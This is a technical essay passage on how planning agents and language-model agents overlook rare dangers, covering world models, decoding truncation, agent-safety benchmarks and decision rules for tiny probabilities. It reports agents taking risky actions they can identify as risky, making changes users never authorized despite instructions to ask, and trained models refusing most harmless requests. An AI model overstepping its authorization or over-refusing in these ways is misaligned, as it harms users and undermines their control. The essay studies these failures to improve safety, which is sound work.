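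A dataset can cover an action well and still contain none of its rare outcomes. If the robot has crossed a kerb 1,000 times without falling, the crossing is well covered, but the data used to estimate the model's error probably contain no falls either. MOReL has the same limit. It treats any highly uncertain step as leading to a state from which the agent cannot recover, which protects against unfamiliar situations more than against rare accidents in familiar ones.

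Robust planning avoids this gap by assuming the worst transition probabilities within a plausible range. By the rule of three, 50,000 uneventful steps are compatible with a fall rate as high as 3 in 50,000. If the penalty for a fall is 50,000, assuming that rate everywhere would add an expected penalty of 3 to every step, so the robot would refuse many safe actions. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to worst-case methods.

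Engineers can also write a known hazard into the model, for example by making the simulated robot fall on one in every 100,000 steps. The model then doesn't have to learn the event, but 400 rollouts would still miss it 94% of the time unless the engineers also sample it deliberately or subtract its expected penalty from each plan's score. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model toward specified rare events, and in a small test on driving scenes it found them more effectively than the best of 40 random samples. This steering works only if the model can generate the event.

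Recorded failures also need to stay in the training data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) notes that new data contain fewer unsafe events as a policy improves, so a safety predictor can forget earlier failures. The method keeps unsafe examples in a separate store and continues to train on them.

### Testing the model before relying on it

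Engineers can first count how often the event occurs in the training data. If it occurs, they can start rollouts from the real states just before it. Suppose a robot falls one time in ten when a wheel slips off a kerb. Because the rollouts start at the slip, a few hundred are enough to show whether the model reproduces the fall at roughly the right rate.

If the data contain no example of a rare event, engineers can add an artificial one to copies of the data at different rates, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They then train a model on each copy and find the rate at which the event disappears from the rollouts. The rollouts should start just before the event. Otherwise, the event might be missing because too few rollouts were sampled, even if the model had learned it.

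The test should include safe actions as well as dangerous ones, and record the type and timing of each failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that models whose predicted success rates tracked the real ones could still be wrong about which failures occurred and when.

Engineers should repeat these checks after training a policy inside the model, starting from the states that the new policy visits most. A model that was accurate for the operators' cautious driving in the recorded data may be wrong about what happens when the robot crosses kerbs at full speed.

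## Checking whether a language-model agent considers unlikely consequences

Before acting, many language-model agents write out what they expect an action to lead to, and this text influences which action they choose. Often they have no simulator that could produce a rare outcome by chance, so unless training has already made the model avoid a dangerous action, the danger affects the decision only if the model writes it down.

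### How a language model chooses its words

A language model writes one token at a time. Its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and it gives each of them a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A decoding method turns these probabilities into text. Plain sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability and removes nothing. The usual alternatives remove or shrink the less probable continuations:

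- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, sets all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. The set is large when many tokens are plausible and small when only a few are.
- Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales. A temperature t below 1 shrinks small probabilities, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.
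- Beam search extends several partial texts at once, keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones at each step and returns the best complete text. Chat systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

With top-k or top-p, a sentence becomes impossible if even one of its tokens falls outside the permitted set.

Engineers have good reasons to cut off improbable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p after finding that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote incoherent text under plain sampling and repeated itself under beam search. The paper traced the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tokens that are each improbable but that GPT-2 chose too often as a group. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller,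 2023) proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the model writes has a true probability above zero. The guarantee does not cover the tokens that the threshold removes, some of which may begin an accurate warning.

### A harm with fifty wordings

Suppose an agent is about to empty a folder on a company server, and its model predicts what will happen. The model assigns 90% probability to a harmless result, split across three wordings at 60%, 25% and 5%. It assigns the other 10% to the loss of customer records, split evenly across 50 wordings, such as "the invoices disappear" and "client histories are gone", at 0.2% each.

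The table shows how often each method would produce the harmful outcome, and how often it would if a single wording had the same 10%. For simplicity, each wording counts as one choice.

| Decoding method | Harm split over 50 wordings | Harm in one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10% | 10% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 5.3% | 10.5% |
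| Temperature 0.5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| Always the most probable wording | 0% | 0% |

Top-k and top-p at 0.9 completely remove the harm that is split across many wordings, even though they keep a harmless wording with a probability of only 5%. This depends on the setting, since top-k with k = 50 would keep 47 of the harmful wordings.

Real models choose one token at a time instead of a whole wording, so the result also depends on where the wordings diverge. If all 50 begin with "Unfortunately", that opening has a probability of 10%, and top-p at 0.9 keeps it. Each continuation then has a probability of 2%, so top-p keeps 45 of the 50, and the harm remains as likely as before. If the 50 wordings begin with 50 different words, top-p removes them all at the first step.

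Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described a related problem in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they mean the same thing. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by adding up, over the listed answers,

P(all wordings of the answer) − P(the listed wording)

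If the listed answers are the most common harmless wording and one harmful wording, this comes to (90% − 60%) + (10% − 0.2%) = 39.8%. That is less than the 59.8-point gap between the two listed wordings, so the competition cannot change which answer ranks first and does not affect the result of a test with one right answer.

To weigh a risk, an agent needs the outcomes' probabilities as well as their ranking. Suppose emptying the folder gains 1 unit and losing the records subtracts 50. If the chance of losing the records is 10%, emptying the folder is worth about −4. If the agent counts only one wording of that loss, with a probability of 0.2%, the action appears to be worth about +0.9. Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning before comparing outcomes corrects this error. Some explicit decision rules also give answers that depend on how finely the outcomes are divided.

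### Why a sentence's probability is not an event's probability

The 10% in this example is the probability that the model writes about lost records. The actual chance of losing them might be 30% or one in a million. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct, and that nothing in the training objective refers to the world. Newspapers report plane crashes but not uneventful landings, so a model trained on news could mention crashes far more often than they happen. Software manuals mostly show commands that work, so a model trained on them could mention failures less often than they happen.

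The probability of mentioning a danger also depends on the prompt. A model that continues a routine progress report may almost never mention data loss, but if the prompt asks what could go wrong, nearly every continuation describes a danger. A hazard that appears in one of 10,000 progress reports might be among the first three listed in answer to that question. An agent that uses truncated sampling may therefore still consider rare dangers, although listing them doesn't prove that it gives them the right weight.

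An engineer can check whether truncation is why a consequence is missing by generating forecasts from the same prompt with and without truncation, then grouping the results by meaning. If the consequence appears in the unrestricted forecasts but never in the truncated ones, truncation is removing it. A consequence that the model mentions in 10% of unrestricted forecasts has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 30. Much rarer outputs require special estimation methods.

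### Omission, zero weight and failure to recognize

An agent may never generate the harmful consequence, which is the failure most like a search tree with no branch for an event. It may instead generate the consequence but give it no weight, for example by writing that the folder could hold the only backup and then emptying it anyway. Or it may know that deleting unchecked files is dangerous but not recognize that emptying this folder would do that. This last failure can hide likely harms as easily as rare ones, so it is not necessarily a form of probability discounting.

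Each failure calls for its own test:

| Failure | Test | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never generates the consequence | Collect many unrestricted forecasts for the proposed action | The consequence is missing from all of them |
| The agent gives the consequence no weight | State the consequence and its probability in the prompt, then vary the size of the loss | The agent acts the same way whatever the loss |
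| The agent does not recognize the risk | Ask about a general description of the action, then about the actual record | The agent identifies the risk only in the description |

In the test for weight, the engineer might state a gain of 1 unit and a 1% chance of a loss. An agent that maximizes expected utility should accept the gamble if the loss is 10 units, an average loss of 0.1, and refuse it if the loss is 10,000 units, an average loss of 100.

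### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of a gap between what agents know about risk and what they do. The researchers ran agents in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the agent's tools, and selected 328 records of runs that contained a risky action. They turned each record into three tests. The knowledge test described the situation and the action in general terms, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they were important, and asked whether the action was risky. The identification test asked the same question about the full record. In the execution test, the agent took over just before the risky action and had to continue safely.

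All nine models passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests. They passed between 60% and 88% of the identification tests, with an average of 78%, and between 5% and 26% of the execution tests, with an average of 13%. More capable models did not have a consistently smaller gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it.

Truncation is unlikely to explain these results. Tang and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model, which leaves only the most probable token, yet the models still did almost perfectly on the knowledge test. The drop between the knowledge and identification tests suggests that the models did not always recognize consequences they knew about. The further drop in execution could mean that the agents never generated the consequence while working, or that they generated it but gave it no weight. The scores fit either explanation. Tang and colleagues do not settle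 the cause, but they suspect that safety training relies too heavily on conversations rather than tasks with tools.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Every case in the knowledge and identification tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The execution tests came from situations in which some agent had already gone wrong, so they were harder than typical tasks. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Most importantly, the tests did not single out rare outcomes. A language model graded the likelihood and severity of the harm together, and many of the risks, such as deleting unchecked files, were ones a careful person would expect.

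### Side effects of ordinary requests

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents do more than the user authorized. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of permitted changes and recorded anything else as collateral damage. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the 11 models also commented on a linked internal ticket.

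Agents caused collateral damage in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description, even though the instructions told the models to ask in such cases. It was 8.4% for the other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overall rate, at 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus the highest, at 25.9%.

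These are common mistakes, and the benchmark does not measure how serious they were. It also ran each model only once per task. Even if a model had completed all 201 tasks without collateral damage, by the rule of three its rate of such damage on similar tasks could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is far too high for an agent that could delete a production database.

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks. Four of its nine types of risk arise from ordinary requests, including steps done in the wrong order and false assumptions about missing details. One request is to book theatre tickets with "the card we used last time", although the account holds several cards. The study found persistent failures among 13 agents, but these too concerned details the agents overlooked, not improbable events.

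### Agents that can simulate before acting

Giving an agent a simulator might help it notice consequences it would otherwise overlook. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The four kinds of task included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and two grid puzzles. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

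Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of each of six models, left one unchanged and raised two by only one or two percentage points. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost all of them and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate first, average performance fell on every kind of task. Agents tended to fail more when they used the simulator frequently, as they repeated simulations without settling on a plan.

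This experiment measured ordinary task success, but it is relevant to rare dangers because a hazard in the simulator can influence an agent only if the agent decides to run a simulation and interprets the result correctly. The agents also often simulated only one future, to confirm what they already expected, and one simulation will almost never include a rare disaster.

### Asking for failures before acting

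A direct remedy for omission is to make the model list possible failures first. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) prompt the model to list specific harms, explain the consequences of each, and set constraints that would prevent them before it answers. They tested the prompt on requests for unethical help in law, medicine and finance, and had other language models rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Across three small open models, the average rating fell from 3.22 without the prompt to 2.19 with it. A prompt that only told the models to be safe reduced it to 2.62.

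Kim and colleagues also trained models to write such lists, but those experiments gave weaker evidence that listing harms helps. In a controlled comparison, they trained one copy of a model to list harms and another to list positive goals. The two copies became equally safe, but both refused 98% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. A different model that also received reinforcement learning refused 36% of them, or 32% when its reward included a penalty for needless refusals.

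None of this shows that the method finds rare side effects. The training examples listed an average of 2.4 harms each, so a rare danger would have to be among the first two or three to appear. Longer lists do not always help. When Kim and colleagues asked for between one and 11 lines of reasoning about possible failures, a model with 32 billion parameters was safest with two to five lines, and its score declined slightly with more. Asking an agent with tools about specific kinds of harm, such as lost data, money spent or messages sent to the wrong person, may work better than asking it for more harms.

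### Separate checks before an action

Since models identify risks more reliably than they avoid them, Tang and colleagues added a risk checker. The agent proposes an action, a second copy of the same model rewrites the situation in general terms, and a third copy looks for risks. If the third copy finds one, the agent has to propose a different action. The table shows the share of execution tests that four of the models passed.

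| Model | Agent alone | With safety instructions | With risk checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 17% | 45% |

Across the eight models in this comparison, the average rose from 14% for the agent alone to 45% with safety instructions and 69% with the checker. Helpfulness ratings were similar with the checker and with safety instructions. In the model examined more closely, one round of criticism produced most of the benefit. But a checker built from the same model as the agent is likely to miss the same dangers, so it is better suited to catching risks that the model knows about but the agent fails to consider than dangers that the model never generates.

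An agent that must ask the user before acting does not need to predict the exact harm. In a follow-up test on 115 of the harder office tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed three models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. Collateral damage fell by 52–71%, while the share of completed tasks fell by 13–17 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, damage visible to outsiders fell from 12.2% of runs to none, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. Because the instruction was only part of the prompt, an agent could ignore it. A program that blocks the action until the user agrees would give stronger protection.

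### Learning to forecast pitfalls

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a separate model to warn an agent about approaching failures. They ran the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times on each training task. Another language model then compared successful and failed runs, marked the steps where things began to go wrong and wrote a warning for each. The trained warning model reads every action the agent proposes and either does nothing or issues a warning, after which the agent can reconsider.

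The forecaster raised the agent's success rate from 54.6% to 78.9% on ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for long tasks, and from 72.7% to 80.4% on a set of web-browsing tasks. Predicting further ahead helped more. In earlier experiments on ScienceWorld, predicting only the result of the next action raised success to 58.5%, while predicting events up to the next subgoal raised it to 66.7%.

The forecaster could itself learn to ignore pitfalls, because most steps in its training data needed no warning. A version trained on the natural proportions issued warnings at only 3.2% of ScienceWorld steps. When Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of steps with and without warnings, the warning rate rose to 26.4%, and the agent's success rate rose from 67.2% to 72.3%. Because of this rebalancing, the forecaster's warning rate does not measure how often pitfalls occur.

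These pitfalls were also common enough to appear in a few runs of each task. The ScienceWorld training set had 708 tasks, so three runs of each makes 2,124. A danger that occurs in one run in 10,000 would be missing from 81% of sets that size. Engineers would have to add such dangers deliberately, for example from accident reports.

### Sampling several futures instead of one

Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should propose several hypotheses and simulate each, instead of seeking confirmation for one. This would help most when the simulated futures differ in substance. In the folder example, 1,000 forecasts sampled with top-p at 0.9 would never mention lost records, while 29 forecasts from plain sampling would have a 95% chance of mentioning them at least once. The engineer should therefore count the distinct outcomes in the forecasts, since 1,000 versions of "the disk has more free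 space" describe only one outcome.

Plain sampling produces more variety but also more nonsense, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found with GPT-2, so a person or a program has to filter the results. Even if outcomes appeared in the sampled text exactly as often as they happen in the world, sampling would find very rare dangers as slowly as ordinary rollouts do.

Asking the model for a list of distinct failures takes much less computation, because the request makes dangers appear more often in its output. For the same reason, the agent can't use the frequency of a danger in those answers as its probability. The list can include the possibility that the folder might hold the only copy of the customer records, but the estimate of how often that happens should come from backup logs and past incidents. Often the agent can avoid needing an estimate by checking whether another copy exists before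 it deletes anything.

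## Identifying the decision rule that the agent in effect follows

Philosophers have proposed several rules for ignoring small probabilities and worked out where each one goes wrong. An agent that ignores rare outcomes by accident often behaves much as if it followed one of these rules. An engineer who identifies the rule can use the known objections to it to predict the agent's mistakes.

### The explicit rules

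The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the early 18th century that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls the simplest version of this idea naive discounting. The agent removes every outcome whose individual probability is below a threshold t, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and maximizes expected utility.

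*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) puts forward tail discounting as a repaired version that takes into account how extreme an outcome is as well as how probable. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes a share t of the probability from each end and rescales the rest. It compares actions by the expected utility of what remains and uses the full expected utility only to break ties.

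A third rule keeps the extreme outcomes but makes their utilities less extreme. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, lowers the highest utilities to the level that the agent has at most an ε/2 chance of exceeding, and raises the lowest utilities in the same way. Kosonen's stochastic discounting is similar but treats gains and losses separately, for example by measuring both from the status quo.

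Two other rules can also make an agent accept a rare disaster, even though they do not discount probabilities. With bounded utility, the utility of every outcome lies between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. With a chance constraint, the agent picks the best action among those whose probability of breaking some limit is at most ε.

The delivery robot's shortcut gains 1 unit per trip and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 50,000. The table shows how the rules with a threshold would value it.

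| Rule | Threshold of 1 in 1,000 | Threshold of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | +1 | −4 |
| Tail discounting | +1 | −3.5 |
| Trimmed utilities | +1 | −4 |
| Chance constraint | allowed | forbidden |

Bounded utility limits how much a loss can count but has no probability threshold, so the shortcut's value depends on that limit. The shortcut is worth +0.9 if the limit is 1,000 and −1 if it is 20,000.

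### Why plain sampling comes closest to tail discounting

The St. Petersburg game, for which Bernoulli proposed his rule, shows what sampling does to an expectation that rare outcomes dominate. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands on heads. If that happens on toss k, the player wins 2^k, and the probability of this is 2^(−k). Each possible result therefore adds exactly 1 to the expected value:

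½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, yet half of all games pay only 2.

Suppose an agent estimates the game's value by playing it N times and averaging the payoffs. *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (Gut and Martin-Löf, 2015) restates William Feller's result that the average divided by log₂ N approaches 1 in probability as N grows. For 1,024 plays, log₂ N is 10. An agent that dropped every outcome rarer than 1 in 1,024 would keep the first ten terms of the sum, which also add to 10. The two figures agree because 1,024 plays will usually include most of the payoffs up to about 1,024 and few of the larger ones.

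The agreement is only rough at this sample size. The median of the average over 1,024 plays is between 12 and 13, because a few larger payoffs often turn up. About 12% of batches of 1,024 plays contain a payoff of at least 16,384, which alone adds at least 16 to the average. Gut and Martin-Löf show that as N keeps doubling, the difference between the average and log₂ N approaches a fixed probability distribution rather than a single number, so it still varies between batches even when N is large.

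This game does not distinguish between the explicit rules, because they give it similar values. With a threshold of 1 in 1,024 at each end, its value is about 10 under both naive discounting and tail discounting, and about 11 under trimmed utilities.

A lottery with a million equally likely prizes, from 1 unit to 1,000,000, does distinguish naive discounting from sampling. Each prize has a probability of one in a million, so naive discounting with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 removes them all and leaves nothing to average. Pruss uses a similar lottery to argue that the rule needs amending. By contrast, the average of 1,000 sampled prizes will typically be within about 9,000 of the true mean of 500,000, even though the sample leaves out at least 999,000 of the prizes.

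Tail discounting also gives the right answer here. It removes the 1,000 smallest prizes and the 1,000 largest, and the mean of the others is still 500,000. The sampler misses about the same prizes. When it takes N draws from a continuous range of outcomes, on average 1/(N + 1) of the probability lies above the highest draw and the same share lies below the lowest. A thousand draws therefore miss about the top and bottom thousandths, as tail discounting would with a threshold near 1/N.

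Trimming utilities gives the same mean for the lottery as tail discounting, but it describes a sampler's behavior slightly less well. Trimming replaces the utility of an accident with that of the worst ordinary trip. A sampler that has drawn no accidents leaves them out and spreads their probability over the outcomes it has drawn, which is the rescaling step in tail discounting.

### Where the match with tail discounting fails

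Tail discounting always ignores the same outcomes, whereas a sampler ignores different ones each time. As before, N independent trips all avoid the loss with probability (1 − p)^N. With up to 50,000 samples, a single loss is enough to make the average negative. The robot therefore makes the safe choice with probability

P(refuses the shortcut) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is a smooth curve with no cut-off. The table compares it with two explicit rules for a robot that draws 10,000 samples, with the gain still at 1 and the loss still at 50,000.

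| Probability of the loss | Expected utility | Tail discounting, threshold 1 in 10,000 | How often the sampler refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | takes it | takes it | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | takes it | takes it | 10% |
| 1 in 30,000 | refuses | takes it | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | refuses | takes it | 63% |
| 1 in 3,000 | refuses | refuses | 96% |

As p rises, the sampler shifts gradually from mostly taking the risk to mostly refusing it. It refuses 10% of the time when p is about 0.1/N and 90% of the time when p is about 2.3/N, which is about 22 times as high. A threshold of 1/N is therefore only the middle of a wide range.

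In the second row, the robot sometimes refuses a shortcut it should take, an error that no discounting rule would produce. When the probability of the loss is 1 in 100,000, the shortcut is worth about +0.5, but one time in ten the robot samples the loss and refuses. An event that appears once in N samples gets a weight of 1/N, whatever its true probability p, so the average overweights it by a factor of 1/(Np). With 10,000 samples and a probability of 1 in 100,000, that factor is 10.

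The threshold also changes with the computing budget. Kosonen lists thresholds that people have openly proposed. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton more recently chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A planner that draws 500 samples ignores dangers 20 times more likely than Buffon's limit. It would have to draw about 2 quadrillion samples to reach Monton's.

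The threshold can even differ between options within one decision. In the earlier tree-search example, the program ran nearly 10,000 simulations of the shortcut and only 17 of the usual route, so it could overlook a much more likely danger on the usual route than on the shortcut.

Finally, a sampler has no tie-breaker. Suppose two routes are identical except that one also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident. Under tail discounting, the routes tie at first, and the agent then compares their full expected utilities and picks the safer one. If a sampler draws no accidents, the routes also tie, but it might pick either.

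### Constraints checked on sampled scenarios

Some agents use their samples to enforce a requirement instead of computing an average. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) describes the usual criterion, which accepts a decision if it meets the requirement with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Testing this exactly requires complete knowledge of the probabilities. In Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach, the agent instead draws N random scenarios and chooses the best decision that meets the requirement in all of them.

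For example, the delivery robot might choose its top speed on wet pavements by simulating N emergencies, such as a dog running out, and picking the highest speed at which it could have stopped in time in every one.

*Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) gives Calafiore and Campi's formula for how many scenarios are enough. If the agent adjusts d quantities and accepts a probability β that the guarantee fails, it needs

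N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/ε) ln(2/ε)

With 15 quantities, a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a β of 1 in 100,000, this comes to about 250,000 scenarios.

Campi and Garatti later proved a tighter result, which belongs to the theory that *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) reviews. The chance that the chosen decision breaks the limit more often than ε is no greater than

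Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), for i from 0 to d − 1

which is the chance of seeing fewer than d failures in N trials when each fails with probability ε. The same example then needs only about 38,000 scenarios. When d is 1, as it is for the robot's top speed, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the formula behind the rule of three. About 3,000 scenarios are then enough for 95% confidence that the robot will fail to stop in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies.

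The agent in effect follows an imprecise chance constraint. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) stresses that the failure probability of the chosen decision is random, because it depends on which scenarios the agent drew. The theorems also assume a convex problem, in which any decision between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. A choice between two routes does not meet this condition, though a choice of speed can.

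Unlike an average, a sampled constraint rules out a plan after a single bad scenario, however large the gain. Suppose the accident on the shortcut costs 5,000 instead of 50,000, so that the shortcut is worth taking. If the robot averages 30,000 samples, it will refuse the shortcut only if it draws six or more accidents, which happens 8% of the time. If it instead rejects any route on which a sampled scenario contains an accident, it will refuse the shortcut 95% of the time.

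The reverse mistake is also possible, because a constraint does not account for how bad a violation is. An action with a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 50,000 units satisfies a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the risk adds 25 units to the action's expected loss. Engineers who use the scenario approach therefore have to consider the size of the harm when they choose ε. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses this approach to control systems under random disturbances.

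### Matching other mechanisms to rules

The table lists the rule that comes closest to each of the mechanisms in earlier sections.

| What the agent does | Closest explicit rule | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Averages N random rollouts | Tail discounting, threshold near 1/N | The neglect is random, and a sampled rare event counts for too much |
| Fits a world model to n recorded steps | Tail discounting, threshold near 1/n | The same, and extra rollouts do not lower the threshold |
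| Forecasts with beam search or top-k sampling | Naive discounting | The cut-off is a number of continuations, not a fixed probability |
| Clips each reward | Bounded utility | The limit applies to each reward, so many clipped losses can still add up |
| Divides GRPO advantages by the standard deviation | Bounded utility | The limit depends on the group size, and the other rewards change the scale |
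| Enforces a limit in N sampled scenarios | Chance constraint | The true failure probability varies from sample to sample |
| Stops searching at a fixed depth | None | It ignores outcomes because they are late, however likely they are |

Beam search resembles naive discounting because both judge each possibility separately. The earlier example of a harm with 50 wordings illustrates what Kosonen calls the outcome individuation problem, in which every outcome falls below the threshold if the agent divides outcomes finely enough. She considers treating outcomes as the same when the agent has no preference between them. For a language model, this would combine wordings with the same meaning, and also different harms that are equally bad.

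Clipping rewards causes a different mistake, in which the agent treats a far worse outcome as little or no worse than a bad one. Beckstead and Thomas give a large-scale example. If there is a limit to how bad suffering can be, and 10¹⁰ people suffering for a year already comes close to it, then 10⁸⁰ people suffering is hardly any worse. Such an agent might accept an even chance of the larger disaster in place of the smaller one, if the other half of the gamble gave one person a second enjoyable day. Similarly, a robot whose penalties all stop at −1 would accept hitting a pedestrian instead of a litter bin to save a few seconds.

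An engineer who cannot see inside an agent can distinguish the rules by changing a hazard in the simulator:

- If the agent's choice varies between random seeds, it is probably sampling. A larger budget should then make it refuse more often.
- If the agent accepts a risk only after the engineer splits one loss into many equally bad ones with different descriptions, it resembles a naive discounter.
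- If the agent reacts to the probability of a common hazard but not to its size, something is limiting the penalty or treating it as a simple violation. Raising the gain will eventually tempt an agent with bounded penalties, but not one that obeys a constraint.

### Does sampling protect an agent from Pascal's mugging?

Some people have argued that ignoring rare outcomes is sometimes an advantage. Their example is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The promise is almost certainly false. But if utility has no upper limit and the agent assigns some nonzero probability to the stranger being able to deliver any finite reward, however large, the stranger can raise the offer until paying has a higher expected utility than refusing.

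The argument that a finite sampler is safe from this runs as follows:

1. An agent with limited computing power cannot evaluate every possible world, so it should draw a finite sample of worlds and judge its actions by the results in those.
2. Worlds in which the stranger is honest are so improbable that they will be missing from practically any sample the agent can afford.
3. Worlds outside the sample have no effect on the decision, so the agent will almost never pay.
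4. As computing power grows, the estimate approaches the true expected utility. Sampling is therefore a legitimate approximation, and the agent can keep an unbounded utility function.

The second and third steps are correct for plain sampling. Suppose the stranger asks for 1 unit, offers 10²⁴ units in return and is honest with probability 1 in 10²⁰. Paying has an expected value of about +10,000 units, but the chance that a million samples include at least one honest stranger is 1 in 100 trillion.

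The fourth step undermines the conclusion. If the estimate approaches the true expected utility, an agent with enough samples will pay. The agent is protected only while its estimate is badly wrong, and each improvement in its computing power weakens that protection. Someone who thinks paying is a mistake must therefore object to the expected-utility calculation itself, on grounds other than sampling error.

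One reply to the argument is that a lack of computing power does not justify ignoring the offer. The agent has been told the size of the reward and has an estimate of its probability, so it only has to multiply the two. If it has some other reason to ignore such offers, it could do so without random sampling by working out what a sampler with N samples would probably do and adopting that as a fixed rule.

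A second reply is that the first step requires only that the agent use few samples, not that it draw each world at its natural rate. The agent is using samples to approximate a sum, and it can do that well while drawing some worlds more often than they occur. With importance sampling, it could draw the honest stranger half the time and multiply each of those samples by its importance weight, which is 2 in 10²⁰. Each would then contribute 20,000 units, and with ten samples the agent would pay 99.9% of the time. When samples are few, this method is more accurate than sampling at the natural rate. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) similarly concluded that people who can simulate only a few outcomes should simulate the extreme ones more often than they occur.

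A model of human behaviour in *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) does not answer this second reply. The paper simulates people who draw one sample from a distribution that favours extreme payoffs. Like real people, they offer only small sums to play the St. Petersburg game. But the model also assumes that the utility of a gain is the gain raised to the power 0.35. This alone makes the game's full expected utility finite, equal to that of about $2.50 for certain in a version whose smallest prize is $1. The low bids are therefore no evidence that oversampling extremes is safe when utility is unbounded.

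Relying on small samples to defeat muggers is also open to the practical objection that the planner will miss real dangers. A planner with 500 samples ignores the accident on the shortcut, which is a well-documented danger, for the same reason it ignores the fanciful danger from the stranger.

### Could a designer adopt the rule openly?

A designer might accept all this and still say that dangers below some probability are not worth considering. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) notes that the idea of a negligible or "de minimis" risk is common in public health and risk assessment. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an online essay on Pascal's mugging, looks for a principled definition of a probability small enough to ignore but concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

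The alternatives also have unwelcome consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance that the ticket works is below 1 in 10²¹. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory implies that we should accept such long odds, that we should turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

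The first of Barrington's four objections to ignoring improbable possibilities is that the result depends on how the agent divides them up. Suppose two commanders can each test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore possibilities with a probability below 0.3%. If the first missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it. The second would hit one of two buildings, with 99 or 101 people in them, each with a 0.2% chance. The rule forbids the first test and permits the second. This objection doesn't apply to a plain sampler, because it draws a stray missile equally often in both cases.

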